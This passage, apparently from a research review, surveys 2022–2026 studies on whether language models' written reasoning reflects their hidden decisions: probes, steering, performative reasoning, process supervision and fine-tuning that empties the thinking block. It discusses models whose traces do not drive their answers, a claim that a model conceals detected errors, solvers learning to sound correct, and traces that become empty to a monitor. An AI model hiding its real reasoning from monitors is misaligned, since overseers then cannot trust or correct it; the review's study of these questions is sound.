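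There is also evidence that the signal for a coming tool call differs from the signal that the request needs a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if a model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, Qwen3-8B made the wrong choice on 41.7% of arithmetic problems, mostly by using a calculator it did not need. Linear probes could often detect both the need for a tool and the coming call, but in the late layers at the last prompt token, the two directions were nearly at right angles. The call signal may still follow from surface features of the request, such as the length of a sum.

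Steering provides stronger evidence of causation, but Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model generated its trace. The vector could have acted on the early state, the wording of the trace or the tokens that begin the tool call. Cox and colleagues also steered throughout generation, and acknowledge that part of their effect may come from biasing the final answer directly. Wu and colleagues changed the hidden state only at the last prompt token and still switched the model to a chosen tool in 56–78% of pairs. However, their prompt had already started the tool call, so the model named the tool without writing a trace, and the experiment didn't test whether the effect would last through one.

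Two more tests would help clarify the Baby Shark case. Researchers could steer the model only once, before the first reasoning token. They could also give the steered trace to the unsteered model, similar to how Macar and colleagues moved traces to prompts without a hint. If the unsteered model also set the volume to 100, the written argument would be enough to produce the tool call.

Steering failed in 445 of the 800 cases in the table of flip rates. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that some early decisions are so strong that extra reasoning does not change them. This interpretation counts both flips and failures to flip as evidence of an early decision, which makes the claim hard to disprove. In another of their examples, steering may have failed for a different reason, because the model checked the tools in writing. A user asks for an application's name and version, and none of the four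 available tools provides them. Steered towards making a call, the model first writes that it needs a weather function, which isn't on the list. It then goes through the four tools, finds that none fits, and correctly declines.

In at least one reasoning model, an early signal of the answer had little influence on it. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a probe could predict the model's answer before the trace, with an AUROC above 0.9 on one task (spotting anachronisms). But steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly any more answers than steering along a random direction. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on the trace.

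### A decision that becomes readable late

In *Why2Speak* (August 2026), Mendi and Bent found a very different pattern in Qwen3-8B. Their model reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak at about 13% of the points in the data, for example to correct a wrong date that the group has accepted. They compared their probes with a text-only classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt. They also tested within one type of conversation at a time, so that a probe could not score well just by detecting the type.

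| Point at which the probe read the hidden state | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Text-only baseline, no hidden state | 0.631 |
| Before the trace | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the trace | 0.976 |

For the first three quarters of the trace, the hidden states predicted the decision about as well as the words of the prompt did. If the model had decided earlier, the probe would probably have detected it. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to output its decision with no trace, and the same kind of probe predicted that version's decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone.

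The late rise is harder to interpret. By the end, the model may have written that it should stay silent, and the probe could be detecting that sentence. It could also be detecting the word about to come, a possibility Han, Kim and Jeon warn about in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026). The trajectory is also based on 196 examples and has no measurement between 75% and the end. In longer, complete conversations, Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal before the trace began, which the text baseline could not explain.

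Their behavioural tests give better evidence that the trace matters. The untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent without a trace, and at 23.2% with one. With a trace, it also missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Some of this effect comes from having any trace at all. Cutting the trace in half changed 27.7% of decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The first half of the real reasoning therefore had some influence, even though a probe at the halfway point could barely predict the outcome.

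The two experiments differ in how much the prompt reveals about the right action. For many requests, it is obvious whether to call a tool, while the right moment to interrupt a conversation depends on details that word frequencies hardly capture. A model might plausibly make the first kind of decision while reading the prompt and the second while writing, and the flips that Esakkiraja and colleagues produced were concentrated on requests with long traces. The models and probes also differ, so testing this explanation requires varying how obvious the action is while holding the rest fixed.

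An early reading can also be a default that the model later abandons. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a question that a model tends to answer with "walk", although the right answer is "drive". In five of the six runs that ended in "drive", a tool that describes hidden states in words still produced "walk" before the model had written its choice. Most of the correct answers came after long deliberation. Six runs is a very small sample, but it shows how a probe could find a clear early answer that the trace then reverses.

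Esakkiraja and colleagues propose penalising high confidence in the early probe during reinforcement learning, so that the action depends on the model's reasoning. When a request is obvious, a model can rightly decide at once, and the penalty might only train it to hide or delay that decision. Mendi and Bent tried a related idea without a probe, giving a model a 30% bonus for a correct decision that changed when they cut its reasoning trace short. Across three training runs, the advantage of real reasoning over filler was 6.3 to 11.0 percentage points, no better than the 12.6 points before training. Mendi and Bent suspect that the bonus rewarded dependence on having a trace, regardless of its content.

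## Reading the answer before the reasoning states it

If a model settles on its answer early in a trace, a later edit may have little effect. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues investigated when two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer. They call reasoning performative when a model continues to deliberate in writing although its hidden states already show strong confidence in the final answer. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, explains in its summary of the paper that the term does not imply deception.

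### Three ways to predict the answer

At each point in a reasoning trace, the researchers used three methods to predict the model's final answer. Every question had four options, and the target was the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct.

An attention probe reads hidden states. An ordinary linear probe looks at the state of one token, which may hold nothing about the answer if the model is in the middle of an unrelated sentence. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. In its simplest form:

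aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)
p(answer) = softmax(W Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at token i, q and W are learned in training, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. On MMLU questions, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe was correct 31.9% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

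To force an early answer, the researchers cut the trace short, as Lanham and colleagues had. They then inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, followed by the opening of an answer, and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters.

For the remaining method, the researchers gave the text so far to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked which answer the first model was heading for. They told Gemini not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. Gemini's accuracy therefore measures what the trace has disclosed. If Gemini were free to solve the question, it could often guess the model's answer to an easy one without the trace.

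### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU in which most questions require only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer often matched the final answer from the start, well before Gemini could predict that answer from the written reasoning. In one trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods matched the final answer much less often at first, and they improved together.

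To quantify the difference, the researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose:

gap measure = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

Suppose that over a trace, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.8 to 0.9 and the reader's from 0.3 to 0.9. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.6, so the gap measure is their difference, 0.5.

| Model | Questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
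| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

This fits the difficulty gradient that Jia and Mu found by corrupting steps. The contrast is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. The measure also doesn't count a constant lead, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader would score zero. This matters for GPQA-Diamond, where the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on about 40% of questions at the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces. Two independent random guesses would both be wrong on 56%, so some answers to hard questions were readable early too.

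Model size seems to have a similar effect. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The best probe's average accuracy was 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73.4% for the one with 32 billion and 88.0% for the full DeepSeek-R1. A large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out, which would make the same question harder for the small model. However, the smaller models also had different training, and accuracy rose over the trace in much the same way in the three models between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

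In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning trace and looked for the largest jump in the model's confidence, which they call the commitment boundary. They found that its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. However, the researchers had discarded every question the model could answer correctly without a trace. Performative reasoning is probably most common on those questions, so discarding them may have hidden much of the effect of difficulty.

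### What a forced answer can miss

Forcing an answer is an off-policy edit, because the researchers end the reasoning where the model would have continued. Boppana and colleagues suspect this is why forced answers often did worse than probes on the smaller models.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, kept the first tenth of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces on a set of 500 mathematics problems. From that point, they either forced the model to answer immediately or let it finish reasoning, sampling eight free continuations per problem. On 208 problems, the free continuations usually reached the right answer but the forced answer was wrong. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations gave −50, while the forced answer was 50. The forced answer still had the wrong sign when they kept 80% of the trace.

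Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer before it can state it. The sign error suggests that forcing an answer can distort it. But free continuations are weak evidence that the model already had the answer, because it can solve the problem in the text it goes on to write. It solved 82% of the problems from scratch. In another example, the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value in calculating 256, so the model may not have finished the calculation.

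Models sometimes keep reasoning after the marker that ends their thinking. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted this marker partway through reasoning traces. With one method of choosing the stopping point, QwQ-32B wrote a second end marker later in its answer in 34% of cases on average, usually after more reasoning, compared with 1% for Qwen3-14B. Boppana and colleagues avoided this problem by reading only the first token after the inserted text.

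### Backtracking and changes in confidence

Traces often contain apparent changes of mind, such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If these appeared just as often when the model was already confident in its answer, they would be only stylistic. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step that backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. They then selected the traces in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout.

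For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 traces met this standard. Apparent changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. According to the paper's abstract, such steps occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but these rates differ only about twofold.

The timing of individual steps was harder to match to changes in the probe. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after the probe's confidence shifted by 20 points as in other ten-step stretches. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results depended heavily on the size of the shift and the length of the stretch. Frequent backtracking therefore suggests that the model was unsure about a question, but a particular "Wait" does not mark the moment when its answer changed.

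*Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" before the answer's probability jumps, when the model is usually rethinking, from one after the jump, when it is usually checking a result it has already reached. Models pick up the word mainly from training data, according to *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026). In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that almost never wrote "wait", accuracy in mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. The paper also found that language models used as judges can show trends in revision opposite to those human labellers see, which is a reason for caution about the backtracking rates, since those depend on Gemini's labels.

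### Editing text after the answer has settled

Probes can save computation by showing when to stop a trace. Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace once the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, this saved 67.7% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33.4% with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS, it saved 61.3% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 94.9% of the accuracy, and on GPQA-Diamond it saved 26.1% and kept 98.2%.

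These results suggest that the skipped text would rarely have changed the answer if the model had written it undisturbed. Only an edit can test whether altering that text would change the answer. Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on competition mathematics problems by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they cut the trace off at the commitment boundary and corrupted numbers in what remained. In the other, they kept the full trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. Then they forced the model to answer.

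| Share of numbers changed | Original answer kept, early numbers changed | Original answer kept, late numbers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Late edits did much less damage, but at the higher rate they still changed the answer in 28% of runs, more than expected if the late text had no influence. The comparison also makes late edits look less harmful, because those traces still contained an intact derivation, while the traces with early edits had no intact text after the damage. Corrupting early numbers in a full trace would show whether the later text can make up for them.

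Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated from hidden states when the answer had settled, then replaced the text of later steps that barely changed this estimate. Final accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance.

None of these edits gave the model a good reason to reconsider. An inserted objection might have more effect, because even an answer that the probe predicts with high confidence can change. In one trace that Boppana and colleagues describe, the model had to choose what some Python 3 code prints. The probe reached 90% confidence in an option that follows the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

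### Is the probe reading the next word?

Han and colleagues object that an answer probe may be detecting the model's next word rather than its decision. Just before a model writes "Alice", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. If Alice is also the final answer, a probe that detects only the next word will seem to have detected the decision.

To separate the two, they looked at tokens just before the model named a wrong candidate, at a stage when it had not yet named the right one. From the same hidden states, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another of the same design to predict its final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles with several interchangeable candidates, and they kept only runs that ended in the right answer. Their measure subtracts what guessing would achieve:

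gap = [accuracy for next mention − E(1/(K − 1))] − [accuracy for final answer − E(1/K)]

K is the number of candidates, and E is the average over puzzles. The next mention has the higher baseline because it is never the final answer in these cases, so there is one fewer candidate to guess from.

With Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 0.966 for the next mention (baseline 0.234) and 0.221 for the final answer (baseline 0.186), so the gain over baseline was about 0.70 larger for the next mention. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240. For Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before.

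The probe scored low on the final answer, but it could detect an artificial signal for one. When Han and colleagues added a signal for the right answer to the hidden states, at a tenth of its full strength, accuracy rose from 0.221 to 0.317. The score may have been low because Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on these puzzles without written reasoning, so partway through a puzzle it may well not have had an answer to detect. In that respect, DecisionDepth is more like GPQA-Diamond than a recall question.

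In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the model's hidden state from just before one wrong candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then wrote the other name in its reasoning trace in 70.0% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the states alone.

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their main result. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. Like Boppana and colleagues, they used an attention probe over the whole trace so far. They tested positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. At one of the two layers they studied, the probe's accuracy above baseline was 0.628 for the final answer and 0.230 for the next option mentioned. The probe could predict the final answer even before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model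 got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%, so it was not solving the questions itself.

The two results differ in model, task, probe and choice of positions. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably on the puzzles, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The counterexample makes it less likely that Boppana and colleagues were merely detecting the next word on MMLU. So does the trace about the New World Order, where the probe's confidence was already high before the model started writing. Neither shows that the answer was final at that point.

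### Predicting an error without being able to fix it

A successful probe shows that information is decodable, but not that it is causal, which would mean that changing it changes what the model does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested for both properties in a signal that a trace will end in a wrong answer.

A linear probe was trained on hidden states from the end of Qwen2.5-3B's traces for 100 mathematics problems. On 200 other problems, it separated wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. In a smaller test that used only the first step of each trace, the AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished wrong traces from right ones, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 respectively on a scale of 1 to 5.

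Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them. The evidence for concealment is weak, because their text classifier used word frequencies and could not check arithmetic. In one of their examples, the model calculates a week's milk production as 260 × 30 litres, a mistake visible in the text.

The probe might also be detecting hard problems instead of faulty traces. To check, the researchers compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B produced both kinds on 18 problems, and its wrong traces had a higher average error score, 0.48 against 0.28. The one reasoning model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, produced both kinds on only 14 problems, and its wrong traces scored slightly lower on average than its right ones.

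They then tried to use the signal to improve accuracy. For steering, they took the probe's error direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, and subtracted it from each hidden state h in proportion to how much of it was there:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 removes the error direction completely, and larger values reverse it. The researchers also used the probe to choose among 12 traces, asked the model to revise its answers, and inserted hidden states from correct traces into new attempts (activation patching).

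| Intervention | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering with α = 8 | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Choosing among 12 traces by probe, not at random | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Revising every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Patching in states from a correct trace | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Patching in an equal blend of old and new states | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

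Yuan and colleagues infer that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The interventions show that the signal is hard to use, but not all of them test whether it is causal, because choosing among finished traces and asking for revisions do not alter the error signal inside the model. The poor result for choosing among traces also casts doubt on whether the signal is diagnostic. At least one of the 12 traces was correct for 88% of problems with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. A probe that could reliably tell good traces from bad ones for the same problem should have come closer to those figures, but choosing with the probe did worse than a majority vote, which reached 75% with both models.

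Patching alters hidden states, but blending states from two different texts damaged the output so badly that the result reveals little about the error signal in particular. Subtracting only the error direction in the patching experiment did less damage. It left the smaller model's accuracy at 65% or slightly below and raised the larger model's from 33% to 47%. The larger model's percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, which would make the rise two extra right answers. That is too few to establish whether the signal is causal. A more direct test would add the error direction to traces that were going well and see whether the model started to make mistakes.

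Other signals have been easier to manipulate. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues flipped many of the tool-use decisions that their probes could detect in advance. The causal information in a mathematical trace may also be specific to each question, in which case no single error direction would capture it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, provide some evidence for this. They took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer directly. Only some led to the correct answer. For each question, they averaged the successful states, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and rotated a single hidden state towards the result before the model answered. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's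 accuracy on direct answers from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Using one average direction for each task, instead of one for each question, left accuracy at 46%.

Researchers need the correct answers to build these directions, because they have to know which states succeeded. Some directions may therefore carry little more than the answer, and the method cannot yet repair an error that nobody has identified. Mehrafarin and Konstas propose training a model to predict the right direction from the question. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training might teach models to act on their error signals, but they did not test this.

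## Supervising the steps of mathematical reasoning

Training on reasoning traces has effects that last beyond a single run, unlike editing a trace. Developers supervise reasoning about safety rules and penalise unwanted thoughts, but the effects of such training are easiest to study in mathematics, where researchers can check the answer and often the steps.

### From step labels to a reward model

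Process supervision begins with labels that mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. A process reward model learns to predict these labels, and gives each step a probability of being correct. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. To score a whole solution, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the step probabilities:

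score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In a hypothetical example, a three-step solution whose steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.34, while one with 0.9 at every step scores 0.73.

Developers can use these scores to rank solutions. The solver, the model that writes the solutions, makes many attempts at a problem, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Ranking improves the choice among attempts but leaves the solver's weights unchanged, so the solver would write the same mixture of good and bad traces if asked again.

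Developers can also train the solver on the scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives log qₜ as a possible reward for step t, so that reinforcement learning makes highly rated steps more likely. This changes the solver, but the textbook warns that if the reward model rates plausible steps above valid ones, the solver may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Human labels are expensive, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists automated judges and sampled continuations as common substitutes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the sampling method. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. That label measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is valid.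 When Jia and Mu put errors into Gemma's GSM8K solutions, only 3.9% led to a wrong answer, so this method would have given the false steps an average label of about 0.96.

The method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no step labels. A reward model judges every step and then the whole solution, but training rewards it only for its judgement of the whole solution. Its step judgements should improve to the extent that it has to check the steps to predict the outcome.

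### Which early experiments changed the solver

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

These researchers did alter the solver. They trained some versions to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision. They trained others by expert iteration, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The solver generated 96 candidates, a reward model or a check of the final answer was used to choose among them, and the solver was trained to imitate what was chosen. The table shows the share of wrong answers and, among right answers, the share with at least one wrong step.

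| Solver's training | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
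| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Models trained only on final answers got nearly as many problems right as models trained to imitate human solutions, but their correct answers came with more wrong steps. In one problem about changing face masks, a model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

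Most of the improvement in answers came from choosing among several solutions. The solver that had imitated human solutions was wrong 41.1% of the time when it wrote a single solution, 22.3% when the answer was chosen by majority vote and 14.1% when the process reward model ranked the solutions, all with the same weights. Training it against the process reward model lowered the single-solution error to 34.4%, but training it on final answers lowered it almost as far, to 35.0%. With ranking, the process-trained solver's answer error was only 1.2 points lower than the original solver's, and it made no fewer wrong steps. The figures for wrong steps are also uncertain, since the 3.5% would be 0.5% if both raters had to object to a step and 6.5% if one objection were enough.

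The outcome reward model unexpectedly agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. This would explain why training against that model produced fewer wrong steps than training on final answers directly. They doubt that the agreement with step labels would hold outside mathematics, where a bad step such as manipulating a user can improve the measured outcome.

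Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 80 times as many labels but did not train the solver on them. Labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model had rated highly, because each contained an error the reward model had missed. The solver, a version of GPT-4, then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The process reward model's top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems.

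On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed, and process labels again produced better results.

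The paper's abstract describes process supervision as better for training models to solve problems. This is easy to misread, because the supervision improved how the reward model chose among solutions and did not change how the solver wrote them. Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision encourages models to follow reasoning that people endorse, but testing this would have required training the solver on the rewards, which they deliberately left for later work.

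Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters to solve math problems. Their process reward was the share of steps whose results matched GSM8K's worked solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The model trained on this reward answered 63.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for one rewarded for final answers.

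The abstract reports that the process-trained solver's traces were also more valid, but the paper's table contradicts this. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of that solver's traces were valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained solver and 60% for a solver whose reward was nine parts process to one part outcome. According to a judge model, the process-trained solver's long solutions often contained contradictions. If these figures are right, rewarding steps improved the answers but made the traces less valid. The figures may be wrong, though, because the process-trained solver also had a smaller share of matching steps than the outcome-trained one (0.64 against 0.77), even though its training rewarded matching steps.

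### Correct, swapped and shuffled traces

These experiments tried to improve the steps. Training on bad steps is another way to find out what they contribute. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this with iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems introduced by Tian Ye and colleagues. A typical problem describes habitats, the animals in each and the organs in each animal, and asks how many organs a salt marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. Because the generator records which quantities depend on which, a program can check every step of a trace.

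The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The training data always had correct answers, and only the trace before the answer differed between models. Clean traces were valid and contained no unnecessary steps. Swapped traces were valid solutions to other problems. In shuffled traces, the tokens in the opening sentences were scrambled and the rest stayed intact. The table shows the share of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

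| Trace in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although every trace it wrote belonged to another problem. The model trained without traces did slightly better, at 87.6%, so the swapped model's score isn't evidence that the content of a trace is unimportant. Both models could solve short problems without written working. The swapped model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only a fifth of those with 15. Its traces had the form of reasoning but didn't help it solve problems,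 so it learned to decide without them.

On deeper problems, the content of the traces made a large difference. On problems with 20 operations, more than any model had seen in training, clean traces gave 83.3% accuracy, while swapped traces were barely better than always answering zero.

Shuffling a tenth of the sentences did not lower accuracy, even though the shuffled traces never passed the program's check. The two-point advantage at 23 operations is noise, since two clean runs differed by ten points there. The result is less surprising given that the check fails a whole trace for one unreadable sentence, even when most of the working is still there. The opening sentences are also the easiest to do without, because they can depend only on numbers given in the problem. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations was three times as high as with no trace, so a trace can be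 invalid as a derivation and still improve accuracy substantially.

Even the clean model's traces became less trustworthy as problems required more operations. The share of its correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, the grammar and arithmetic were correct and the only errors were misreadings of the problem, usually a step that used the wrong quantity.

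iGSM makes such lucky escapes unusually common. Of the 377 right answers at 23 operations with a wrong input as the fault, 234 survived because the substitution made no difference to the value, and 119 because a later multiplication by zero erased the error. The 31.6% therefore says little about ordinary arithmetic. The upward trend is more informative, because every training trace was valid and nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Puduppully and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so they cannot tell whether the model calculated with the wrong quantity or only wrote it down.

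Training also determined what the traces looked like. When every training trace worked out all the quantities in the problem, needed or not, the model worked out about 2.5 unnecessary quantities per trace on 15-operation problems. Training on clean traces reduced that to almost none. A short, purposeful trace may therefore just imitate the training data, so it is weak evidence that the model planned its solution.

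### Fine-tuning that removes the trace

The swapped-trace model kept producing a trace it didn't need, but a reasoning model can also stop producing a trace while its answers improve. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions whose reference answers included an explanation but no separate trace. By default, Qwen3-8B's software puts an empty thinking block before such an answer, so training rewards the model for reproducing the empty block.

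Before training, Qwen3-8B completed a trace on 73.0% of the chemistry test questions and got 28.9% of all the questions right. After training, it got 54.1% right. Some of the gain probably came from finishing more often, but even on the questions where the original model did finish, its accuracy was only 39.6%.

The trace here means only the text between the thinking markers. The fine-tuned model had learned to write an explanation before its final answer, so some of its working may have moved outside the thinking block. The experiment therefore does not establish that the model stopped reasoning in text, although the thinking block would be empty to a monitor that reads nothing else.

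Accuracy also fell on GSM8K, from 95.3% to 79.5%, and the share of responses with a completed trace fell from 98.4% to 60.2%. Twist and colleagues emphasise that the model was still right 98.4% of the time when it completed a trace. Empty traces also seem to have done little harm. Of all responses, 21.7% had an empty trace and 18.2% had an unfinished one. If all the unfinished responses were wrong, about 93% of those with an empty trace must have been right. Most of the lost accuracy would then come from unfinished traces.

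A simple fix is to leave the empty block out of the training loss, so that the model isn't rewarded for writing nothing. Qwen3-8B then completed a trace on 81.4% of chemistry questions, though its accuracy rose only to 42.8%. When trained on traces written by GPT-5-mini, it completed 99.2% of traces and reached 50.8% accuracy. But supplying traces is not reliable, since another model, Olmo-3-7B, completed only 23.6% after training on traces from the same teacher.

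### Training a model to follow its steps

Other researchers have tried to make the answer depend on the trace. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, turned an experiment with edited steps into a source of training data. They replaced one step of a model's trace with an irrelevant fact, chosen from about 350,000 and reworded to match the original style. The model continued from there, and the researchers scored the edit by s, the fall in the log-probability of the model's original answer. They discarded cases with s below 0.5, where the model had usually ignored or corrected the fact, and above 8, where the text was usually incoherent. They then trained the model on the rest by minimising

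L = Σ ωₜℓₜ / Σ ωₜ + β × Σ ωₜD_KL(p_old ‖ p_new) / Σ ωₜ

averaged over the examples. ℓₜ is the usual loss for predicting token t, and the second part keeps the new model close to the old one. The weight ωₜ is zero for everything up to and including the inserted fact, so the model does not learn to produce irrelevant facts. For the reasoning after it, ωₜ equals w, a rescaled version of s. The model therefore learns most from the continuations that the false step disrupted most.

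To protect accuracy, the researchers added the correct answer to the higher-scoring examples, with weight ηw. This works against the main aim, because pairing a derailed trace with the right answer teaches the model to disregard the derailment. Removing the answer term raised Qwen3-8B's average score on GSM8K from 1.33 to 3.14 but cut its accuracy from 87% to 39%.

| Model | Questions | Average s, comparison model | Average s, LIFT | Accuracy, comparison model | Accuracy, LIFT |
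| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
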